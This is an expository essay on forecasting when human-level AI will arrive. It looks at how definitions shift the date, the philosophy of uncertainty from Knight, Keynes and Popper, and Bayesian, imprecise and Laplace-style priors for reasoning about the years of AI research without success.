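# Forecasting human-level AI when the missing science is unknown

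## What is being forecast, and the three kinds of answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. For years, only a small group of researchers used it, and most of their field regarded them as cranks. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the idea has since influenced trillions of dollars of investment. Governments as well as laboratories now ask when AGI will arrive.

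The date of human-level AI is hard to estimate because no accepted theory specifies what human-level intelligence consists of or what current models still lack, so researchers cannot say how much work remains. AI systems are improving quickly, and by OpenAI's own figures its newest public model solves nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, concedes that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI and that the science of human cognition has its own unsettled debates. It offers a list of ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, as a starting point.

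People disagree about whether anyone can forecast under these conditions. Some answer "5 to 50 years", others "100 to 1,000 years", and others that nobody can know. Comparing these answers requires being clear about what AGI means and what a forecast is.

### Why the date depends on the definition

OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it by cognitive ability, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological model of human intelligence, weights each at 10%, and calls a system AGI when it scores 100%. It leaves out physical skills and specialised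 professional know-how, so a system could reach the threshold and still be unable to do most paid work. A system could also do most office work and still score below 100% because it failed the test of musical rhythm.

A single framework can give several dates for human-level AI. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of those adults on each one, while a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost all of them. Either could be called "human-level", and the second might arrive years after the first.

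Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how much the choice of definition matters. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. But the expert surveys he cites show the same pattern. They put even odds on machines beating human workers at every task by 2047, and on full automation of labour only by 2116. Two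 people whose forecasts are decades apart may therefore expect the same technology but define AGI differently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) says the shared term creates an illusion of consensus.

By late 2026 some people claimed that the event had already happened. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report of the briefing reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The ARC Prize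 Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar environments, rated Astra the best model it had ever tested but declined to call it AGI (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Both executives lead companies that profit from the claim. Neither tied it to a particular test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and no generally accepted test exists.

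A vague threshold can still be worth forecasting. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, even though they will argue about whether they have entered the cloud once they reach the first haze. Ord thinks AI has reached the haze. Vagueness matters more for shorter forecasts. If reasonable people could disagree by ten years about when a system crossed the threshold, a forecast of five years loses most of its content, but a forecast of three centuries is barely affected.

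### The vocabulary of forecasting

A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date of AGI, in which the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible year. Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose threshold for AGI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then, because most of the probability is spread over a long tail of later years. His median, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Newspapers would report this forecast as "2030", but a policymaker would learn more from hearing that AGI might arrive next year, might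 be 25 years away, and has a one in five chance of falling outside that range.

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without AGI, 72 points remain, 35 of them in the following term, so the chance of AGI in that term is 49%, or roughly 15% a year. If that term also ends without AGI, 13 of the remaining 37 points lie in the next one, and the hazard rate drops to about 10% a year. One reason to expect such a drop is that developers have been improving AI partly by spending ever more on computing, and Hastings-Woodhouse reports the view that this growth cannot continue much beyond 2030, so the chance of AGI would be smaller in each later year.

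A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a given piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then sees a test result that she considers three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A colleague who started at 1% and interprets the result the same way ends up at about 3%. Both have calculated correctly, but evidence this weak leaves most of people's initial disagreement in place.

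A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance, and about eight in ten of her 80% intervals should contain the true answer. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so the check has to use her record on other questions. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless if her intervals are too wide.

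### Width and location

As 80% intervals, "5 to 50 years" and "100 to 1,000 years" are equally wide by ratio, because each spans a factor of ten. The second looks much vaguer in calendar time, since it covers 900 years and the first covers 45. Ratio is the fairer measure for a question like this one, because forecasting errors usually grow with the length of time being forecast. Missing by one year on a two-year project is about as bad as missing by a century on a two-hundred-year project.

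The two answers differ in where they are centered. For illustration only, the table assumes that each forecaster's uncertainty forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Answer, as an 80% interval | Median | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 years | 16 years | 31% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 316 years | under 0.01% | 2% | 10% |

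Judging by the table, a forecast of "100 to 1,000 years" is less cautious than it can sound. Someone who holds it is 98% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next fifty years, which is as bold as being 98% sure that it will arrive in the next hundred. Either position needs evidence about when AGI will arrive, and not knowing the missing science doesn't provide any. It is a reason to widen the interval, with more weight on both early and late dates.

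Published forecasts by people who have thought hard about their own uncertainty are wider than either answer. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, a factor of 33, with a median of 2038. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. The forecast from Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of the view that AI will arrive early, spans a factor of at least 25.

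### "Nobody can know"

People who say that AGI is unknowably far away are making two claims, that nobody can know the date and that the date is distant. Either can be true without the other. Halley's Comet will return in 2061, which is decades away but predictable. A large earthquake on a strained fault could happen tomorrow, but nobody can predict the date.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions. He warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years, because nobody could have known the date. This one example shows that an event can be near even when nobody can predict its timing, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

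The claim that nobody can know the date needs historical evidence, such as evidence that people trying to time comparable inventions did no better than guesswork. The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor argues along these lines. His summary in the LessWrong discussion *against agi timelines* is that the history of technology shows "you can't time things like this". Some commenters replied that his argument refutes confident dates but not probability distributions. One added that there is no default timeline, long or short, to fall back on when the arguments don't settle the question.

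The claim that AGI is distant needs a different kind of support, such as reasons to think that many discoveries are missing or that each will take generations. It is also hard to reconcile with a strong claim of ignorance. Calling AGI distant means forecasting a low probability for the coming decades, but someone with no information about the date would have no grounds for ruling out next year. One could consistently say that nobody can name the year but good evidence places it after, say, 2100. This is "100 to 1,000 years" without the upper limit, and it needs the same evidence.

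### What kind of gap

All of these answers depend on what today's AI lacks, and people can be ignorant about that in quite different ways.

Sometimes researchers can name a gap but cannot tell how hard it will be to close. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored zero on it, although the total score across all ten abilities rose from 27% to 57%. Later systems may have done better, but forecasters cannot extrapolate from a score that stays at zero, and progress on the other nine abilities is weak evidence about this one. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed, names another gap. He says a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from less reading, whereas current models train on most of the internet. Forecasters can still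 watch for progress on gaps like these and ask how long similar problems took to solve.

A gap that nobody has named is harder to reason about. *views on when agi comes*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a "conceptual AGI" view, in which humanity first builds AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which have to come one after another. Gradient descent, the method of improving a system by many small corrections to its errors, is one such idea, and no list of missing parts could have included it before someone thought of it. The essay tentatively concludes that humanity does not yet have enough of these ideas. Lists of abilities cannot settle whether it does. Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so, so their tests can expose a failure without identifying the idea that would fix it. Their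 list would also omit any ability that psychologists have never isolated.

Other people doubt that any gap remains. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. A February 2026 essay in *Nature* made a similar claim about the AI of that time. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, takes a middle position in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asks only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, though it still falls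 well behind people in some areas.

A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI already exists is putting some probability on the present, and even a small probability can rule out a forecast. The interval "5 to 50 years" leaves 10% for everything before year five, so someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that AGI is already here cannot consistently give that interval.

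## Whether a probability means anything when the science is missing

A timeline assigns a probability to every possible year. Some economists and philosophers have argued that for certain events such probabilities are meaningless, however carefully chosen. If AGI is one of those events, forecasts of "5 to 50 years" and "100 to 1,000 years" are equally meaningless, and we can say only that nobody can know when it will arrive.

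### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty without a basis for calculation

Many of these arguments start from the economist Knight's (1921) distinction among three kinds of probability in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. The first kind can be worked out from general principles, such as the one-in-six chance that a perfect die lands on six. The second comes from counting past cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but if he knows what share burst each year, he can treat the loss as a fixed cost. The third kind, estimates, is for cases with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, whose situation is so unlike any other that records of past cases would not help him. Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can calculate or count, and called the rest "uncertainty". Later writers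 call it Knightian uncertainty.

The date of AGI looks like an estimate in this sense. Nobody can derive it from a theory of intelligence, because no complete theory exists, and there are no past arrivals of AGI to count.

Knight's own conclusion is milder than its current use suggests. He thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. But he insisted that a manufacturer still makes an estimate, also estimates how far to trust it, and acts on both. He also thought that estimates differ from statistics only by degree, since there is probably never a case with no basis for comparison at all. He described checking estimates by grouping one person's judgements across many different situations and seeing how often that person is right, which is close to what forecasters now call calibration.

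Knight also held that the difference between risk and uncertainty matters mainly to people who can pool many cases. He wrote that the distinction makes no difference to the conduct of someone facing a single isolated decision. An insurer can turn the chance of fire into a predictable cost by covering thousands of buildings, but a householder with one uninsured house cannot, even if he knows the chance exactly. A government preparing for AGI is in much the same position as the householder.

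In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book on the same subject, Keynes (1937) ranked things by how uncertain they are. In his sense, roulette isn't uncertain at all, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention are truly uncertain, and he wrote of them, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, so they habitually assume that the present will continue, treat current prices and opinion as a correct summary of future prospects, and copy the majority. Keynes warned that beliefs formed this way are liable to collapse suddenly.

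His warning applies equally to people who adopt the median of an expert survey as a forecast and to people who decline to forecast. A student choosing a forty-year career has to assume something about AI, and if she refuses to think about dates, she will probably assume that things go on as they are.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In a 1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the philosopher Karl Popper made the bolder claim that he had shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its next stages. His core argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* is that history can't be predicted because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which no rational or scientific method can predict.

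Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, used a Stone Age conversation in *After Virtue* (1981) to illustrate the point that predicting an invention in full means inventing it. One man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The first man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done so.

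Popper's premise that knowledge shapes history is hard to deny, but it matters for AGI only if some idea is still missing. If existing methods and more computing power are enough, his argument does not apply.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which a discussion at Mises Wire also identifies as the key step. MacIntyre's story supports this premise for the content of a discovery but not for its date. For example, nobody can say what the next largest known prime number will be, because whoever names it and proves that it is prime has found it. Nobody can predict the wheel for much the same reason. Yet we can give sensible odds that the prime record will be broken again within ten years, based on how often it has been broken since people began using computers in the search.

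Prime hunters have advantages that AGI forecasters may lack. They know that larger primes exist, they have a method for finding them, and they can estimate how much computing the search will take. So a forecaster can estimate the date of a discovery without predicting its content, but she needs something stable to estimate from, such as a search that takes a known amount of computing or a set of similar searches with known durations. Whether AGI forecasters have such a basis is a factual question that can't be settled by logic alone.

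It also helps that people define AGI by what it does. If MacIntyre's prophet had predicted only that people would one day move heavy loads overland with far less effort, he would have invented nothing, and his friend could sensibly have asked how long it would take. The prediction that some machine will match people at virtually any cognitive task is of the same kind.

If the premise covers dates and rates as well as content, it rules out both the prediction that the missing ideas will take a decade and the prediction that they will take centuries.

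Popper also made an argument that applies more directly to extrapolating trends. In a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, he wrote that observing one unique process doesn't help anyone foresee how it will develop. The most careful study of a single caterpillar would not reveal that it will become a butterfly. AI has only one history, so a curve drawn through its past progress could mislead in the same way. An observer who had seen other caterpillars or knew some insect biology could predict the change, but without that knowledge she would have no grounds for expecting the caterpillar to stay a caterpillar for long, either.

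The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, applied this outlook to AGI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses the word "prophecy" for claims about what nobody can yet know. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, he argued that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough, not yet made, in understanding how minds create explanations. But he did not conclude that AGI was remote. He thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone had ever had. Deutsch was writing years before today's language models, so we can't tell from his essay whether the idea is still missing. Even if we accept his position, it supports "nobody can know" but not "100 to 1,000 years".

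### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

More recently, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted that probabilities for unique events can make sense but denied that anyone has good ones. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They object to governments acting on such estimates, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They see three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic and think all three fail.

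Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers have one for car accidents. For extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Estimating a probability by deduction requires a reliable model. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency, but no such relation is known for technological progress. Forecasters are left with subjective judgement, and they disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction through AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record on other questions, gave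 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds.

The complaint about models also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts that assume AGI will need about as much computation as the human brain, and they call the assumptions behind them far more tenuous than those in asteroid modelling. The complaint about reference classes applies less strongly, because earlier inventions and AI milestones at least distantly resemble AGI, while no past event resembles human extinction.

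Their argument about track records mostly doesn't apply to AGI timelines, because it is about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. But many timelines give AGI a substantial chance within a few decades, and a few dozen questions are enough to identify a forecaster who says 50% for things that happen 10% of the time.

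Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but said it didn't mean much, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Much of their objection to forecasts of AGI dates is therefore about how AGI is defined.

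People who refuse to give numbers still make claims about likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, asks, "By how much?" Hickman argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words like "negligible" only hide how much people disagree.

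Numbers can expose contradictions between beliefs, as one of her own examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but who would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times his original estimate. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if he had said only "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

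### Probability as a degree of belief

Bayesians answer Knight directly by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief, which is revised as evidence comes in. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s proposed measuring belief by the bets a person would accept. If someone would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives within twenty years, her probability is 30%. Because this number describes her belief rather than the world, it doesn't require a long run of AGIs.

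Such numbers still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose she would pay 40 cents for that ticket and 70 cents for one worth a dollar if AGI does *not* arrive within twenty years. A trader who sells her both collects $1.10 and will pay out exactly $1, whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a trader can guarantee a profit from someone in this way if and only if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

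Actual bets on AGI would be awkward, since the parties might disagree about whether it had arrived and money might be worth less to them afterwards. A forecaster can avoid these problems by imagining a choice between winning a prize if AGI arrives within twenty years and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red. The share of red balls at which she has no preference is her probability of AGI within twenty years.

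The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction as invalid. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, he said that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. In a series of posts on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agrees with much of the advice given by defenders of Knightian uncertainty, including expecting surprises, admitting that the right hypothesis may be one you haven't thought of, and using wider error bars. But he thinks a careful Bayesian already does all of this.

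The betting argument shows that a probability for AGI can have a clear meaning, but it does very little to show that any particular probability is reasonable. Forecasts of "5 to 50 years" and "100 to 1,000 years" are both coherent, and so is an implausible forecast centred on next week. To choose among them, a forecaster needs evidence, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor were asking for.

### Calibration for an event that happens once

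If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, no outcome in 2035 will show that 30% was the right figure. Others can only check the forecaster's calibration on other questions, much as Knight suggested.

Her record then counts to the extent that the other questions resemble this one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an expert election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe him, because being good at forecasting elections doesn't make him good at forecasting alien landings. For AGI, the most relevant record is probably in forecasting AI milestones, though a forecaster could predict next year's test scores well and still be badly wrong about a missing discovery.

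Hickman gives an example of forecasters handling a seemingly unique event well. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, when some newspapers were still carrying articles that ruled out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman chose this question knowing the outcome, so the example shows that forecasters can adjust such probabilities sensibly in response to evidence, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

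A single outcome can also favour one of two rival forecasts over the other, even though it can't confirm either. If we read the forecasts as the bell curves used earlier, "5 to 50 years" gives about a 31% chance of AGI within ten years, and "100 to 1,000 years" gives less than 0.01%. AGI arriving in that time would favour the shorter forecast by more than 3,000 to 1, whereas ten years without it would favour the longer one by only about 1.4 to 1.

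### Allowing for what the model leaves out

People may misunderstand each other about AI because they follow different rules for reporting beliefs. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, describes two. A speaker following "inside view" norms reports what her own model implies. A speaker following "Knightian" norms first adjusts for flaws and gaps in her model that she can't identify. Someone who can't imagine a future in which humans and aliens cooperate might put the probability of cooperation at "almost zero" under inside view norms and at 10%, 20% or 30% under Knightian ones.

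Ngo adjusts because a question about the distant future may be the wrong one to ask. Someone in 1823 who wondered which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 could have listed every science he knew or could imagine, and he would almost certainly have left out computer science. Ngo suggests that an honest answer might take the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". He thinks Z can be estimated, and that it should be smaller when the forecaster has thought about the subject for longer and her model has made more successful predictions.

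He admits that in practice people often count the Knightian share as "false" because they assume the other side has the burden of proof. In forecasts of AGI dates, this would turn all the doubt about a model into confidence that AGI is far away. The forecaster should instead assign that share to whatever she would believe if she gave up her model.

Doubt of this kind moves confident forecasts most, whichever way they lean. Suppose a forecaster's model gives AGI a 2% chance within fifty years, which is about what "100 to 1,000 years" implies. She sees a one in five chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would put the probability at 30%. Her overall figure is four-fifths of 2% plus one-fifth of 30%, or 7.6%, nearly four times the model's figure. A colleague whose model gives 90%, with the same doubts and the same 30% fallback, ends up at 78%. Both forecasts move towards the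 middle, but the first changes much more in proportion.

### Imprecise probability

Some philosophers think a person whose evidence is thin should hold a set of probability distributions, all of which she regards as reasonable, rather than settle on a single number. Anthony DiGiovanni defends this position. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* criticises him and attributes the position's appeal to the thought that any precise number would be arbitrary when there are so many conflicting considerations. A forecaster may well be unable to say why she chose 34% over 37%.

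Suppose she accepts both of the illustrative curves and everything between them. Her probability of AGI within fifty years then runs from 2% to 90%. A country can spend 10 units on a safeguard that will prevent a loss of 100 if AGI arrives in that time. The expected loss is between 2 and 90 without the safeguard, and the loss is 10 with it. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 10%, but her range includes values above and below that.

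She needs a further rule to decide. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set. Under this rule she should buy, since 10 is better than 90. But she should also pay 89 for the same safeguard, because only the most alarming distribution counts, even if she finds it barely credible. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one distribution. Here it allows both buying and not buying, so it doesn't help her choose.

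The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty in 2010. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 15 if AGI does not arrive within fifty years and costs her 10 if it does. She expects to lose if the probability of AGI is 90%, so under the worst-case rule she refuses. She is then offered the reverse bet, which pays 15 if AGI arrives in that time and costs her 10 if it doesn't. She expects to lose this one if the probability is 2%, so she refuses again. Taking both bets would have gained her 5 whether or not AGI arrived. She can avoid the mistake by considering the bets together, but real decisions about AI come one at a time over many years.

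A person with a wide set of probabilities also learns slowly. Evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming within fifty years would move her range from 2–90% to about 6–96%, which is slightly wider. The most extreme way of holding that nobody can know is to admit every probability between 0 and 1. No evidence would change that range, so a person who held it could not learn anything about AGI even in the month before it arrived.

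A narrower range avoids much of this. A policymaker given "between 20% and 50%" can see how firm the forecast is and still has reason to reject both indifference and panic. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* gives a reason not to go much wider. People can reasonably say that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world without being able to calculate all its effects, so a theory that implies this judgment is unreasonable probably has a mistake in it.

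### From "nobody knows" to "not soon"

People often treat ignorance about AGI as a reason to expect it late. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Alexander names the mistake of arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people applied this argument to AI timelines for years, but when nobody has any idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon". For example, in February 1937 Keynes listed the prospect of a European war among the things whose probability no one could calculate, and the war began two and a half years later.

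Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. Cowen's argument was about AI's effects, not its timing, and he expected radical change "probably pretty soon". He did not infer from uncertainty alone that all would be well. He also argued that the stable world of recent decades was ending anyway, so standing still was not an option, and that AI offered large benefits. He supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. Alexander's summary is unfair to this part of the essay, but fairer to Cowen's statement that existential risk is a "distant possibility", like every other specific future. That is a low probability, and Cowen supports it mainly by saying that no one can know.

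Alexander considers several ways to get from uncertainty to a low probability, and his objections apply to AGI dates too. One is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give each of them 1%, but the answer then depends on how the forecaster draws up the list. If she spreads her belief evenly over the next thousand years, AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in the next twenty. If she spreads it evenly over the next hundred, the chance is 20%. She has no basis in what she knows about AI for choosing either period. Another way is to assume the probability is zero unless there is proof. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he recalls, people took the lack of studies showing that the virus spread between humans as a sign that it didn't.

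His own rule for total ignorance is to say 50%, as one would if asked a question made of nonsense words. This rule can't produce a timeline either. Someone who uses it to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of arriving within a hundred has implied that it has no chance of arriving in the ninety years between. Knight accepted, in a similar case, that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls must bet as if the chances were equal, but he warned against assuming that unknown causes are spread evenly over the possible outcomes.

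The best defence of "not soon" relies on the known fact that most ambitious projects do not succeed in any given year. Alexander accepts this kind of reasoning when the base rate is clear. For example, if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because most drugs don't. Ben Landau-Taylor's appeal to the history of technology might supply a base rate for inventions. The defence works well for next year. How much further ahead it works depends on the yearly chance of success, which the table holds constant for simplicity.

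| Chance of success each year | Chance of failure next year | Success within 10 years | Success within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 2% | 98% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.04% | 99.96% | 0.4% | 2% |

In all four rows, "not next year" is a safe prediction, and all four fit equally well with the observation that most projects fail in most years. The forecast of "100 to 1,000 years" requires 98% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next fifty years. Only the last row, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,500, gives that confidence. To choose among the rows, a forecaster has to decide which projects resemble AGI and how much seventy years of AI research without clear success should lower the estimated chance of AGI in the next fifty.

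## What the years without success imply

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field. If we set aside claims that it has already arrived, they have gone seventy years without success. A forecaster who knows only this about AI can still give odds of success in the next ten or fifty years, and those odds are her prior.

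### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every possible value of that chance was equally likely. For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and p is the unknown chance that it produces AGI.

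For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), and the average for n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). After n failures, the probability of another is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability of success is 1/(n + 2). After seventy years without success, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. By the same steps, the chance of success within m more years is m/(m + n + 1), which is 12% for ten years and 41% for fifty.

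Using the rule is like pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the trials began, and counting them with the real results. Statisticians call these a virtual success and a virtual failure. Without the virtual success, the rule would assign zero probability to an event that had never happened.

The virtual results also make the rule far too optimistic at the start. The rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, as Davidson points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

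### Removing the unit of time

The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, which the problem doesn't determine. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a two in three chance of being quiet as well. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, before any data, the rule gives a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance if it is one trial but a 1 in 11 chance if it is ten.

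For AGI, the choice of trial length now makes little difference. After seventy years without AGI, the chance of achieving it within the next fifty is 38% if a trial lasts a decade and 41% if it lasts a year. The choice mattered much more in 1956, when the chance of AGI within the first decade would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

The problem goes away if we divide time into ever shorter trials. With k trials a year and n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is km/(km + kn + 1). As k grows, the 1 becomes negligible and the chance approaches m/(m + n). Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula for events that have never happened.

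Under this formula, the median wait equals the wait so far, which is 70 years, so AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2096. The 80% interval runs from 8 to 630 years. The chance of arrival is 5/75 within five years and 50/120 within fifty, so about 35% of the probability falls between 5 and 50 years. About 35% also falls between 100 and 1,000 years (1,000/1,070 minus 100/170). The two shares nearly match only because the wait so far happens to be 70 years. Since 70 is 14 times 5, and 1,000 is about 14 times 70, the two ranges lie about equally far, by ratio, on either side of 70.

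Someone might prefer to start counting in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and turned much of the field towards deep learning. She has only fourteen years of failure to count, so her median wait is fourteen years. She gives about 52% to "5 to 50 years" and 11% to "100 to 1,000 years".

### What the formula assumes

Sevilla and Erdil want a prior that expresses complete ignorance. They describe an event by its average rate, such as once per century, and require that the prior stay the same when someone switches from years to months. The only such prior gives equal weight to every tenfold span of rates, so a rate between once per decade and once per century is as likely as a rate between once per century and once per thousand years.

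This scale-invariant prior works well for events that have happened before, but fails for events that haven't. Because there is no slowest possible rate, the total weight on ever slower rates is infinite, and the prior implies that AGI will never arrive. Sevilla and Erdil call this kind of result absurd and avoid it by adding one virtual success, which gives m/(m + n). They acknowledge that this makes slow rates artificially unlikely, and warn that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed.

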